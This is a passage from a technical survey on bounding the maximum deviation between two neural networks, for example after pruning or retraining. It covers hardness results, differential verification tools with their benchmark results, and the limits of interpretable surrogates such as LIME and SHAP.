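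The network has one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For each of the three terms in a clause, one unit adds 1/3 to the output if the term is true and nothing if it is false. A fourth unit subtracts 1/3 if two terms are true and 2/3 if all three are, so every satisfied clause adds exactly 1/3 and every other clause adds nothing. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't avoid the puzzle, because rounding each input to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer, never lowers the output.

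If the reference network always outputs zero, the maximum deviation for a formula with $m$ clauses is $m/3$ when some assignment satisfies every clause, and lower otherwise. (The output can be negative, but never below $-m/6$, so negative values don't affect the maximum.) An algorithm that always computed the maximum deviation quickly could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT quickly. It is also NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from formulas in which at most 90% of the clauses can be true together, so even telling a maximum of $m/3$ from one at least 10% lower is NP-hard.

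The problem stays hard when the reference is more realistic. The proof in *Geometric Path Enumeration* takes any single-network verification problem and compares the network with a copy that also encodes the specification, so that the two differ by ε or more only at an input that meets the specification. Froese and colleagues prove a stronger result for networks with at least two hidden layers. For any fixed reference of that kind, it is coNP-hard to decide whether another network computes exactly the same function. Their proof adds to the reference a second network that may or may not be zero everywhere. Unless P equals NP, no fast method can therefore estimate the maximum deviation to within a guaranteed factor, even a factor of a thousand, because such an estimate would separate zero from non-zero. With only one hidden layer, checking for exact equality is quick, but measuring the largest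 difference remains hard.

Teuber and colleagues show that proving Top-1 equivalence, which compares the networks' labels instead of their scores, is also coNP-complete. Their proof constructs two networks that choose different classes only at inputs that solve a given verification problem. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the exact complexity class for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid as an open question.

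### Few inputs, many units

Froese and colleagues show that the exponent on the network's size in the worst-case running time must grow in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$. Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how slowly 3-SAT must be solved. It rules out running times such as $2^d$ times a polynomial in the network's size, which would be fine for the many tabular models with only five or ten inputs. Enumerating regions is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case.

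Their hard cases consist of three-unit bumps like the one in the running example. Suppose a firm wants to choose one person from each of three departments so that all three know one another. Every employee gets a number, and the network has one input per department. The output has a bump of height 1 wherever an input equals the number of someone in that department. For every two acquaintances from different departments, it also has a ridge of height 1 along the line where their two inputs add up to the sum of their numbers. The numbers are chosen so that no two such pairs have the same sum. If a suitable trio exists, the output reaches 6 at their numbers, where three bumps and three ridges overlap. Otherwise it never exceeds 5. With $k$ departments the network needs only $k$ inputs, but finding its maximum solves the selection problem, and no known method for that is fundamentally faster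 than trying combinations of people.

For a fixed number of inputs and a fixed depth, enumeration takes polynomial time, so the problem is easy for a shallow network with one or two inputs. If the depth can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input, because one number can encode all the choices in its digits and successive layers can extract them one by one. Such a network is a function of one variable, so it could be plotted in principle, but the plot would need far too many points.

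### What hardness means for a given pair

None of these results shows that a particular pair of networks is hard to compare. NP-hardness concerns an algorithm's performance over all possible cases, many of which are trivial. For example, two copies of the same network have a maximum deviation of zero, however large they are. The results also don't rule out fast methods that give loose bounds, or exact methods that are usually fast but sometimes take impractically long. Exact comparison of tree ensembles is also NP-complete, yet it succeeded on ensembles of 1,000 trees.

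The hardness result still holds when small random changes are made to the weights of these artificial networks. Soltanalian showed mathematically that adding independent random noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight, for weights between −1 and 1, leaves the answer to the verification question unchanged with high probability. So unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly, no exact verifier has a polynomial expected running time for every network disturbed in this way. But Soltanalian does not claim that typical trained networks are hard, and training may well produce networks that look nothing like encoded logic puzzles. We therefore have to try a given pair to find out how hard it is.

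### The Lipschitz shortcut

One way to avoid looking at every region is to use a limit on how fast the difference between the two networks can change. A measurement at one input then limits the difference at all nearby inputs. The maximum rate at which a function can change is called its Lipschitz constant. If the difference $f - f_0$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ and we measure a deviation of $v$ at some input, the deviation at distance $r$ from that input is at most $v + Lr$. In the running example, $L$ is 800.

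But finding the Lipschitz constant is hard too. For a ReLU network with one output, it is the steepest slope in any region, so computing it exactly means searching the regions again. Froese and colleagues credit Virmaux and Scaman with proving in 2018 that this is NP-hard for Euclidean distance, even with one hidden layer. Froese's group extends the result to other distance measures and shows that having few inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. With two hidden layers, even approximating the constant within any fixed factor is NP-hard.

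A valid upper bound on the constant, however, takes little computation. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so only the weight matrices can stretch distances. The product of the layers' maximum stretches therefore bounds the stretch of the whole network. For $f$, if we measure the distance between two vectors by the largest difference between corresponding entries, the first layer has a maximum stretch of 1 and the output layer has a maximum stretch of $1 + 800 + 1600 + 800 = 3201$, so the bound is 3201. This is about four times the true constant of 801 because the bound ignores how the negative weight cancels part of the positive ones.

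In a deep network these errors multiply. Each copy of the folding function $t$ has weights 2 and −4, so it contributes a factor of 6 to the product, although it never stretches distances by more than a factor of 2. For ten copies, the product is about 60 million and the true constant is 1,024, so a deviation bound based on the product would be valid but too loose to be useful.

Some special architectures avoid this difficulty. If all weights after the first layer are non-negative, a ReLU network computes a convex function, and Froese and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant takes polynomial time to compute when distance is the sum of the absolute changes in the inputs. Even then, finding the network's largest output can be NP-hard. One of Soltanalian's examples has two units for each connection in a graph and only positive output weights. Finding its maximum over a box solves the NP-hard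 problem of splitting the graph's nodes into two groups with as many connections as possible between them.

### Small neighbourhoods and large sets

Verification tools for neural networks have improved a lot despite the difficulty of the worst case, but mostly on a narrower problem than finding the maximum deviation. Wei and colleagues noted in 2022 that evaluations had largely been limited to small neighbourhoods of individual inputs, typically with a radius of at most 0.1 on normalised features. They also noted that the methods examined a single network, in effect comparing it with a constant.

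A small neighbourhood is easier because most units don't switch inside it. A unit that stays on passes its input along unchanged, and a unit that stays off outputs zero. Either way it is linear and creates no new regions. If $u$ units do switch, they allow at most $2^u$ combinations of on and off, which is 1,024 for ten units and about $10^{30}$ for 100. In the running example, all three extra units stay off within 0.1 of 0.25, so both networks are linear there and checking the two endpoints proves that they agree. On the whole interval, all three switch.

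Covering a large set with small neighbourhoods is practical only when there are very few input features. If 20 features each run from 0 to 1, a cube of radius 0.1 fills about one part in 100 trillion of the box. If the set is instead made of balls around data points, there is only one local problem to solve per point, which may be manageable. But small balls can miss what the certification set is meant to reveal, such as the capital-loss dip in the income data. Teuber and colleagues also regard guarantees around chosen points as too local, and designed an equivalence property that can hold over large parts of the input space.

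### Readability or structure?

The computation is easy for some models because of their structure, and a model can have the right structure without being readable. Wei and colleagues instead credit interpretability for the easy cases, and readable models do often allow an exact calculation.

A tree with a million leaves is far beyond what anyone could read. Comparing it with an eight-leaf reference still takes at most eight million overlap checks. An additive model with 10,000 features is just as unreadable, and the maximum still splits into 10,000 small problems. Even a neural network can be easy. If we remove the ReLUs, a network of any depth collapses into a single linear function, and *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) points out that verifying it reduces to linear programs. Such a network may have millions of weights that mean nothing to a human reader.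 (The ease also depends on knowing the weights exactly. The same paper shows that if each weight may vary within a tolerance, verification becomes at least as hard as the problems in NP, even for these linear networks.)

Conversely, the computation can be hard even when every part of a model is readable, as in a large forest of small trees. Wei and colleagues don't count forests as interpretable, so this is not quite a counterexample to their claim.

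Networks with a small Lipschitz constant are an intermediate case. Designers can build one by limiting how much each layer may stretch distances. The product of these limits bounds the network's constant, so nobody has to compute it afterwards. Suppose two such networks have one input and a constant of at most 1 each. Their difference then has a slope of at most 2, so a gap that rises from zero to 0.8 and falls back again must be at least 0.8 wide, which rules out a spike 0.002 wide. These networks are no more readable than any others, but a search is much less likely to miss a large disagreement between them, as Wei and colleagues observe.

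Their paper comes close to this structural account, because it uses the number of leaves, the number of pieces and the smoothness of the functions to measure how hard it is to maximise the deviation. Its emphasis on interpretability is reasonable as a practical rule for single trees and additive models. A person can only take in a model with a few simple pieces, so the models people call readable tend to be the ones for which the computation is easy. Interpretability is a much weaker rule for excluding models, since it would reject the huge tree and the Lipschitz-limited network along with the networks that really are hard to compare.

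Another response is to change the definition of interpretability. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) approaches interpretability through how hard it is to compute answers to questions about a model. If interpretability is defined this way, its link to easy computation is no longer an empirical claim, and a million-leaf tree may count as interpretable even though nobody can read it.

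## Proving a bound on the difference between two networks

Three tools published in 2020, ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and MILPEquiv, could already prove upper bounds in the form of epsilon-equivalence, but only for small networks or pairs with very similar weights, and mostly for inputs close to a given example. Wei and colleagues nevertheless wrote in 2022 that developing a way to verify two models together "remains for future work". Their remark is still mostly accurate for the much larger certification sets they had in mind.

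### Joining the two networks

The easiest method to try first is to join the two networks into one that computes $f - f_0$, called a product network, and run a verifier built for single networks on it. The two networks can have completely different architectures. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a variant to compare a network with a circuit, a small part of the network that is supposed to reproduce some of its behaviour. Its joined network outputs both sets of scores, and a verifier checks that the two scores for the correct class stay within a tolerance of each other for every input near a given one.

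The simplest verifier uses interval arithmetic, which carries the lowest and highest possible values of each unit through the layers. In the running example, where $x$ lies between 0 and 1, the three extra units of $f$ output at most 0.301, 0.3 and 0.299. Their output weights are 800, −1600 and 800, so together they contribute between −480 and 480. Adding $x$ puts $f$ between −480 and 481. Since $f_0$ lies between 0 and 1, the difference lies between −481 and 481.

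Part of this error arises because the calculation treats the $x$ in $f$ and the $x$ in $f_0$ as unrelated numbers. *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) illustrates this with $3x - x$ for $x$ between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic gives a range from −4 to 4, although the true range is −2 to 2. Keeping $x$ as a symbol avoids this, because the expression simplifies to $2x$ before any numbers go in. Splitting the input range into negative and positive $x$ also helps, narrowing the result to −3 to 3.

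In the running example, keeping the symbol cancels the shared $x$ and lowers the bound from 481 to 480. Also splitting the input at the kinks (0.699, 0.7 and 0.701) gives exactly 0.8, because no unit switches inside any of the four pieces. Splitting alone would not have been enough, because plain intervals still allow differences of up to 478.4 on the last piece, even though all three extra units are on and cancel exactly.

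Most tools that split the input halve it, because the kinks of a deep network are hard to locate in advance. Ten rounds of halving leave a piece from about 0.6992 to 0.7002 around the top of the bump. If we allow the unit that switches there to output as little as zero, the bound on that piece is 0.96. More halving brings the bound as close to 0.8 as we like, but never exactly to 0.8, because halving never puts an endpoint at 0.7. Ten rounds take very little work with one input, because only the pieces near the bump need further splitting. But an image with 784 pixels has 784 ranges, and halving each of them just once would give $2^{784}$ pieces.

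### Branching on units

The alternative is to split on whether a unit is on or off. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) does this with a linear objective, linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers. Suppose a unit's input $z$ lies between $L < 0$ and $U > 0$, and call its output $y$. A variable $s$, which must be 0 or 1, then describes the ReLU exactly:

$$y \ge 0, \quad y \ge z, \quad y \le Us, \quad y \le z - L(1-s).$$

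Setting $s = 1$ forces $y = z$, and setting $s = 0$ forces $y = 0$. The solver applies these constraints to the units of both networks and maximises $f - f_0$, then $f_0 - f$.

The solver starts by letting each $s$ take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem an ordinary linear program and gives an upper bound, 336 in the running example. It can then branch on the middle unit, whose kink is at 0.7. If the unit is off, $x$ is at most 0.7, and if it is on, $x$ is at least 0.7. After recomputing $L$ and $U$ for the other units, the upper bound is exactly 0.8 in both branches. The input 0.7 reaches this value, so 0.8 is the maximum, and one split is enough to prove it.

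The number of on-off combinations grows exponentially with the number of units, as expected for a coNP-complete problem. MILPEquiv encodes both networks and the property to be proved together as a MILP. According to *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks*, it worked well on small cases, such as two digit-recognition networks with 64 input pixels and 84 ReLU units in total. It could also find the largest radius around a data point within which the two networks remained equivalent.

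Modern single-network verifiers combine fast approximate bounds with branching. Teuber and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN as the fastest tool in the 2024 neural network verification competition, and Marabou as the fastest that runs only on CPUs. Both can take a product network as input.

But joining the networks does not use the most useful fact about a pruned or retrained copy, which is that it is almost the same as the original. The verifier accumulates errors separately in each half and subtracts the results only at the end. For two identical copies of $f$, interval arithmetic gives a bound of 961 on the difference, although the true difference is zero everywhere.

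### Tracking the difference layer by layer

Differential verification, which ReluDiff introduced for neural networks, computes bounds on the difference at every layer. Let $W$ and $b$ be the weights and constants of one layer in $f$, and $W_0$ and $b_0$ those of the same layer in $f_0$. Write $a$ for the values that enter the layer in $f$, and $\delta$ for how far they lie above the corresponding values in $f_0$. Before the ReLU, the new difference is

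$$\delta_{\text{new}} = W_0\,\delta + (W - W_0)\,a + (b - b_0).$$

The first term passes the difference from the previous layer through the weights, and the other terms add the difference that the current layer creates. Both networks receive the same input, so $\delta$ starts at zero. For two copies of one network, $W - W_0$ and $b - b_0$ are also zero, so the difference stays zero through to the output. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) works through such a case and obtains the bound [0, 0].

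Now suppose retraining changes $f$ slightly, so that the factor 800 in front of the bump becomes 801. Bounding the two versions separately gives a bound of 961.6 on their difference. Differential verification uses the fact that the hidden units are identical and only the output weights differ, by 1, −2 and 1. Multiplying these differences by the ranges of the three units gives a bound of 0.6. This is still loose, since the true maximum deviation is 0.001, but it is about 1,600 times tighter than the bound from treating the versions separately.

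If a ReLU unit's input is $n$ in one network and $n + \Delta$ in the other, the difference after the ReLU is $\mathrm{ReLU}(n + \Delta) - \mathrm{ReLU}(n)$. This is $\Delta$ when both units are always on and zero when both are always off. When one is on and the other off, it is the output of the unit that is on, with a minus sign if that unit belongs to the network being subtracted. A unit that may be on or off, depending on the input, is called unstable. Even if both units are unstable, the difference after the ReLU lies between 0 and $\Delta$.

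That last fact is often enough. Suppose retraining leaves the factor at 800 but moves the middle kink from 0.7 to 0.7001. The inputs to that unit then differ by 0.0001 everywhere, so its outputs differ by at most 0.0001. The output weight multiplies this difference by 1600, so the deviation is at most 0.16. This is the exact maximum, reached at every $x$ from 0.7001 up. The separate calculation gives 961 again.

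However, this method does not improve the bound in the original comparison of $f$ with $f_0$. The three extra units of $f$ have no counterparts in $f_0$, so we would have to compare them with units that always output zero. Their full ranges would then count as differences, and the bound would again be 480.

### Better bounds for unstable units

The differential tools differ mainly in how they treat unstable units. ReluDiff often replaces the difference at such a unit with fixed lower and upper bounds, which discards how the difference depends on the input. NeuroDiff uses sloping bounds that keep some of that dependence. It also represents some hidden differences with their own symbolic variables, so that errors can partly cancel in later layers. Adding a variable for every unstable unit would be slow and could reduce the benefit, so NeuroDiff uses rules of thumb to choose which units get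 one.

Paulsen and Wang show the effect on a small network with two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two hidden layers of two units. The second network is a copy with every weight rounded to a whole number. These are the bounds on the difference:

| Method | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding each network separately | −21.83 | 21.12 |
| ReluDiff | −3.11 | 2.56 |
| NeuroDiff, sloping bounds only | −1.97 | 1.42 |
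| NeuroDiff, with a symbol for one hidden difference | −1.65 | 1.18 |

VeryDiff, a tool by Teuber and colleagues, represents ranges as zonotopes. In a zonotope, each quantity is a central value plus a weighted sum of terms that can each vary between −1 and 1. Its range is therefore the central value plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Quantities can share terms, which records how they vary together. Zonotopes handle linear steps exactly, but an unstable ReLU usually adds a new term to cover the approximation error.

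VeryDiff carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each network and one for the difference. Each pair of corresponding units falls into one of nine cases, because each unit can be always on, always off or unstable. Six of these cases introduce no new error into the difference. The other three are two unstable units, and an unstable unit in either network paired with one that is always on in the other.

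If the final bound is above the tolerance, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff halve the input range and analyse each half separately. Smaller ranges give smaller bounds and leave fewer units unstable. VeryDiff estimates how much each input influences the outputs and halves the range of the input with the most influence. It only splits along single inputs, so it cannot guarantee an answer in every case, even with unlimited time.

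These tools check whether the deviation stays within a tolerance the user chooses. The user can lower the certified upper bound on the maximum deviation by repeating the proof with smaller and smaller tolerances until it fails or takes too long. A failed proof does not show that the deviation exceeds the tolerance.

### What differential verification can prove in practice

Teuber and colleagues compared VeryDiff with α,β-CROWN on product networks. The ACAS Xu tests used the 45 collision-avoidance networks and copies with 5 to 30% of their units removed, with a tolerance of 0.05. The digit tests used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a copy with 5% of the units removed, with a tolerance of 1.0 on the scores. The third set of tests used networks that classify particle jets (sprays of particles from collisions) for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and checked a different property,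 which the next subsection explains.

| Tests | Questions | Proofs, VeryDiff | Proofs, α,β-CROWN | Counterexamples, VeryDiff | Counterexamples, α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 306 | 150 | 121 | 153 | 150 |
| Handwritten digits | 701 | 352 | 175 | 62 | 110 |
| Particle jets | 1,600 | 77 | 18 | not compared | not compared |

On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff settled all but three questions. On the digits, it proved twice as many cases as α,β-CROWN but found far fewer counterexamples, which are inputs where the two networks differ by more than the tolerance. Teuber and colleagues suspect that α,β-CROWN found more because its attack techniques search for them directly. NNEquiv, the path-enumeration tool from *Geometric Path Enumeration*, proved none of the digit cases but found 103 counterexamples. It therefore makes sense to run an attack first and attempt a proof only if the attack fails.

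All tools ran on a single processor thread of an ordinary desktop computer, with a limit of two minutes per question for ACAS Xu and the digits. α,β-CROWN might do better on its usual hardware. On the particle-jet networks, VeryDiff's median speedup over α,β-CROWN was more than 300-fold on questions that both tools solved.

Teuber and colleagues also ran VeryDiff without tracking differences. On ACAS Xu, it still proved 149 cases instead of 150, and was usually slightly faster. These networks have only five inputs, so most of the gains there probably come from splitting the input range. On the digits, which have 784 inputs, the number of proofs fell from 352 to 23. Differential verification therefore seems to matter most when there are too many inputs to split.

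Difference tracking also helps after some retraining. In another set of digit tests, the second network had lost 21% or 51% of its weights and then been trained further, which changes the remaining weights too. VeryDiff proved 484 of 3,200 cases with difference tracking and 106 without it.

Researchers disagree about whether joined networks are such a poor starting point. A 2024 paper by Habeeb and Prabhakar defends them. Teuber and colleagues cite that paper but conclude from their own results that specialised tools still do better when the two networks have similar weights. For networks with different structures, joining remains the obvious choice.

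### Proving that two classifiers choose the same class

Differential verification does not help prove Top-1 equivalence, where the two networks must always choose the same class. In the digit tests, tracking the difference slightly reduced the number of such proofs, from 1,433 to 1,401 in one set and from 895 to 885 in another, because it takes time that VeryDiff could have spent splitting the input.

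To see why, suppose we have proved that no score differs by more than $d$ between the networks. If $f_0$ scores one class above another by a margin $m$, then the margin in $f$ is at least $m - 2d$. But Top-1 equivalence must also hold for inputs where $m$ is almost zero. There $m - 2d$ is negative however small $d$ is, so the bound doesn't rule out a change of class.

Teuber and colleagues repair this by requiring the same class only where the reference network is confident. Confidence here means the probability that the softmax function assigns to the top class, computed by exponentiating the scores and dividing by their sum. If that probability is at least $p$, the top score must exceed each of the others by at least

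$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is about 2.2 for $p = 0.9$ and 4.6 for $p = 0.99$. So if the two networks' scores never differ by more than 1, then wherever $f_0$ is 90% confident, $f$ has a margin of at least 0.2 and predicts the same class.

With two classes, the margin condition is equivalent to the confidence condition. With more classes, it also admits some inputs below the required confidence. For five classes and $p = 0.9$, their confidence can be as low as 0.69. A proof still covers every input with the required confidence, but the tool may fail because of one of the extra inputs.

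The particle-jet tests used this property. The detector's hardware has to classify events in real time, so small networks are valuable. The networks had either two hidden layers of 20 to 80 units each or four hidden layers of 20 units each, and five output classes. Teuber and colleagues removed 10 to 50% of the units, retrained the networks briefly, and tried confidence thresholds from 0.5 to 0.9999999. The input boxes covered up to three standard deviations, much more than the small balls around data points used in most earlier work.

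Most of the networks were not equivalent. VeryDiff found genuine counterexamples for 1,427 of the 1,600 questions, so the 77 proofs are out of the remaining 173. α,β-CROWN gave a guarantee for only 10 of the 40 pruned networks. For three of those 10, VeryDiff could not improve on that guarantee, and both tools needed a threshold of 0.9999999, which excludes most of what one would want the guarantee to cover.

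In one case with 10% of the units removed, VeryDiff proved equivalence at a threshold of 0.9 in five minutes. Without difference tracking, it had covered only 19% of the input space after ten minutes, even though it had split the space four times as often. The advantage of difference tracking shrank as the threshold approached 1, because fewer inputs remained to check.

This guarantee depends on the reference network's confidence. If $f_0$ is rarely confident, the property holds trivially, because it applies to almost no inputs. The property also does not bound the deviation itself, so one still needs epsilon-equivalence for that.

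### Comparing two runs of one network

Much of the recent work on relational verification compares two runs of the same network. In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested their tool SABRE on 817 problems involving ACAS Xu networks and image classifiers. They checked global robustness, which requires that any two inputs that are close together, anywhere in the input space, produce outputs that are also close.

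The calculation is closely related to the one for two networks, except that both runs use the same weights, so the term with $W - W_0$ disappears, and the inputs differ, so $\delta$ no longer starts at zero. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* adapts the method behind VeryDiff to this setting. A global robustness result alone does not bound the deviation between two networks.

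SABRE's method of refining bounds could be useful for two networks, though. Suppose the difference $\Delta$ before a ReLU lies between −1 and 1. The difference afterwards lies between 0 and $\Delta$, so it must be zero when $\Delta$ is zero. But the straight lines that the analysis uses as bounds allow anything from −0.5 to 0.5 at that point. SABRE removes this excess by splitting the problem into the cases where $\Delta$ is negative and where it is positive. Fukuda and colleagues report that SABRE solved more problems and took less time than earlier tools that branched on whether an individual unit was on or off, though like VeryDiff it cannot settle every case. They did not try it on two different networks.

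Global robustness can also be used to bound the deviation indirectly. Suppose we have proved that each network's output changes by at most $s$ when no input moves by more than $r$. If the networks differ by $v$ at a tested point, they differ by at most $v + 2s$ everywhere within $r$ of that point. Testing a grid of points would then give an upper bound even for two networks with nothing in common. As with the Lipschitz constant, this is practical only when there are very few inputs.

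### Allowing a small share of exceptions

A proof of epsilon-equivalence fails if even one input exceeds the tolerance. *SimCert*, by Li, Song and Li, calls this overly stringent for compressed networks and requires only that a chosen proportion of the inputs stay within the tolerance. A strict test would fail both a compressed network that exceeds the tolerance on 0.5% of inputs and one that exceeds it on 10%.

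The method first uses differential verification to find two linear functions of the input that enclose the difference between the networks. It then treats the input as random, usually uniform within a box, and uses an inequality from probability theory to compute a lower bound on the probability that these functions stay within the tolerance. An earlier approach used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on the range of the inputs. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also uses the variance and is tighter when the variance is small, as it tends to be for the difference between a network and its compressed copy.

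The paper illustrates the gain with an input $x$ distributed uniformly between −1 and 1. The difference lies between $0.09x - 0.45$ and $0.03x + 0.40$, and the tolerance is 0.5. Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 13.9% on the share of inputs within the tolerance, and Bernstein's raises it to 23.6%. A direct calculation gives a bound of 77.8%, because the upper function never exceeds 0.43 and the lower one is above −0.5 whenever $x$ is greater than −0.556. The inequalities are useful when there are many inputs and a direct calculation is difficult, but their bounds can be loose.

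The paper reports larger certified regions than existing methods on ACAS Xu and two sets of image classifiers. It also presents support for pruned networks as an advance over earlier differential tools. SimCert replaces each removed unit with one that always outputs zero, which keeps the layers aligned. But Paulsen and Wang had already described much the same technique in 2020, and VeryDiff was tested on pruned networks.

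A guarantee of this kind does not bound the maximum deviation. In the running example, $f$ and $f_0$ differ by more than 0.5 only on an interval 0.00075 wide, so they agree to within 0.5 on more than 99.9% of the inputs. A perfect probabilistic verifier would therefore certify the pair at the 99.9% level, despite the bump of 0.8. The percentage is also a share of the box, and real inputs may fall in the small part that the certificate leaves out much more often than its size suggests.

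### How large the networks can be

The largest pairs in the VeryDiff tests have three hidden layers of 1,024 units each, which is tiny by current standards. Even for these pairs, the certification set is only a neighbourhood of a single image. In some tests every pixel could change slightly, and in others 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value while the rest stayed fixed. Proofs over large parts of the input space, such as those for the particle jets, involve networks with at most a few hundred units.

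Differential verification also needs networks with the same number of layers, although padding with zeros can make up for differences in width. It works best when the weights are similar. Teuber and colleagues tested this on networks that distinguish two types of rice from seven measurements. They added up the absolute differences between the two networks' corresponding weights. When the total was below 20, tracking the difference made VeryDiff more than 100 times faster in the median case. The advantage was greatest for totals below 100 and shrank beyond that. It also shrank when the networks had four hidden layers instead of two, partly because approximation errors accumulate from layer to layer. Two networks trained from different random starting points would usually have very different weights even if they agreed on nearly every input, so they are poor candidates for this method.

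The proofs mostly assume exact arithmetic, but a network running on a chip rounds after every operation. According to Teuber and colleagues, none of the available equivalence verifiers comes with a principled argument that its results hold under rounding. They therefore left out tests on networks changed only by storing the weights with fewer digits, where the real difference may be no larger than the rounding error. Reported counterexamples also need checking. In 13 cases Marabou reported a counterexample although every other tool proved equivalence, and running both networks on such an input is enough to expose the mistake.

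None of these tools handles transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The tools require linear layers with ReLUs in between, whereas a transformer's attention layers multiply computed values together. The formula for $\delta$ would need an extra rule for these products, and the bounds would tend to widen at each product.

Some formal methods do reach models of that size, but they prove that two models are equivalent rather than bounding the difference between them. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) deals with versions of one model written in different software frameworks. Related tools represent each version as a graph of operations and apply rewriting rules that preserve the result, until one graph turns into the other. This can show that an engineer has translated a model correctly. It gives no bound on the deviation between a language model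 and its pruned or retrained successor, because changing the weights changes the function, and no rule that preserves the result can turn the original model into the changed one.

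## What a post hoc explanation can and cannot contribute to a bound

Verification tools can bound the difference between two networks only if the networks are small. For a larger network, one alternative is to fit a simpler model that imitates it and compute the simpler model's maximum deviation instead. Wei and colleagues considered this in a 2022 appendix on neural networks and post hoc explanations, but identified a step they did not know how to carry out.

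### Putting a surrogate in the network's place

Let $g$ be an interpretable surrogate for the network $f$, such as a shallow decision tree. Suppose also that the deviation measure satisfies the triangle inequality, so that the distance from $f$ to $f_0$ is never more than the distance from $f$ to $g$ plus the distance from $g$ to $f_0$. Then

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f(x), f_0(x)) \le \max_{x \in C} D(f(x), g(x)) + \max_{x \in C} D(g(x), f_0(x)).$$

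The absolute difference and total variation satisfy the triangle inequality, but the squared difference doesn't. For the outputs 0, 1 and 2, the squared differences from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to 2, but the squared difference from 0 to 2 is 4.

The last term is easy to compute if $g$ and $f_0$ are both trees or additive models. The middle term, $\max D(f, g)$, is difficult because it requires uniform fidelity, a bound on the surrogate's error that holds at every input in the certification set. Wei and colleagues knew of no explanation method that guarantees this, and they warned that the middle term might be no easier to compute than the maximum deviation.

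Certifying the error of a surrogate $g$ is the same problem, with $g$ as the reference model. The problem is NP-hard even when the reference is a constant, which is about as interpretable as a model can be. Being free to choose $g$ doesn't help in the worst case either. For the networks that encode a 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses, it is NP-hard to tell a maximum of $m/3$ from one at least 10% lower. A surrogate with an easily computed maximum and a certified error below $m/60$ would separate the two cases. So unless P equals NP, no fast method can produce such a surrogate for every network.

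When a certified surrogate is available, it bounds the network's maximum deviation from above and below. If $D(f, g)$ never exceeds $e$ on $C$, the maximum deviation of $f$ from $f_0$ is within $e$ of the maximum deviation of $g$ from $f_0$. For example, if a tree surrogate is certified to within 0.05 of the network and its maximum deviation from the reference is 0.6, the network's maximum deviation is between 0.55 and 0.65.

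If the reference is a network too, it needs a surrogate of its own, $g_0$, and the inequality gains a term:

$$\max_{x \in C} D(f, f_0) \le \max_{x \in C} D(f, g) + \max_{x \in C} D(g, g_0) + \max_{x \in C} D(g_0, f_0).$$

Two of the bound's three terms now require uniform fidelity. If both surrogates are certified to within 0.1 of their networks, the bound can't fall below 0.2, even when the two networks are identical. This makes surrogates a poor choice for comparing a network with its pruned or retrained copy, where the true deviation may be far smaller than the surrogates' errors.

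### What the usual methods optimise

People who fit surrogates nearly always measure average fidelity. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes the task as a trade-off between fidelity and simplicity. Its suggested measures of fidelity include the local $R^2$ (the share of the variance in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces) and the rank correlation between the surrogate and the model. It also advises reporting the fraction of test cases with an acceptable local fit, which is useful but again describes most cases rather than the worst one.

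In the running example, the surrogate $g(x) = x$ has an $R^2$ of about 0.995. It fits $f$ very well on average, but it is wrong by 0.8 at the top of the bump. Since $g$ happens to equal the reference $f_0$, comparing the two would give a maximum deviation of zero.

We could instead choose the line with the smallest maximum error, $g(x) = x + 0.4$. This halves the maximum error to 0.4, but the line is wrong by exactly 0.4 on 99.8% of the inputs, so it is a terrible explanation of how $f$ usually behaves. It also doesn't improve the bound on the deviation, because $g$ is 0.4 away from $f_0$ and the two terms still add up to 0.8.

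LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) is a popular method for producing local surrogates. It samples perturbed copies of an input $x$, runs the model on them, and fits a simple function $g_x$ to the results. Nagarajan and Li (2021), in *A learning theoretic perspective on local explainability*, write the usual measure of success, neighbourhood fidelity, as

$$\mathrm{NF} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\, \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim N_x}\big[(g_x(x') - f(x'))^2\big],$$

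where $\mathcal{D}$ is the data distribution and $N_x$ is a distribution of points near $x$. Despite its name, this is an error, so smaller is better. It is an average of squares over nearby points, averaged again over the data. A LIME explanation of $f$ at $x = 0.2$, fitted to samples within 0.1 of that point, would have an error of zero.

Nagarajan and Li prefer a mirrored version, which measures how well the explanations of a real data point's neighbours fit at the data point $x$ itself. They argue that this version is less sensitive to odd behaviour of $f$ away from the data. That is a sensible goal for explaining typical predictions, but the certification set deliberately includes inputs away from the data.

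They also prove that, for methods that fit their explanations to a fixed dataset of $m$ examples, the mirrored error on new data is at most the error on the training data plus a penalty. The penalty grows with a factor that measures how little the neighbourhoods overlap, from 1 when they are identical to $\sqrt{m}$ when they don't overlap, which makes the bound useless. In experiments with neural networks on standard regression datasets, this factor grew roughly as $m^{0.2}$ for reasonably wide neighbourhoods, which is about 6 for 10,000 examples, compared with a maximum of 100. The bound can therefore be informative, but it becomes prohibitively large for high-dimensional data and limits only the mean squared error.

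SHAP, the other widely used method, scores features by holding them fixed rather than by fitting a surrogate to a neighbourhood. It computes the model's average output when some features keep their values from $x$ and the others vary over a baseline, usually the training data. A feature's score is a weighted average of how much this output changes when that feature is also held fixed. The scores add up to the difference between $f(x)$ and the model's average output over the baseline.

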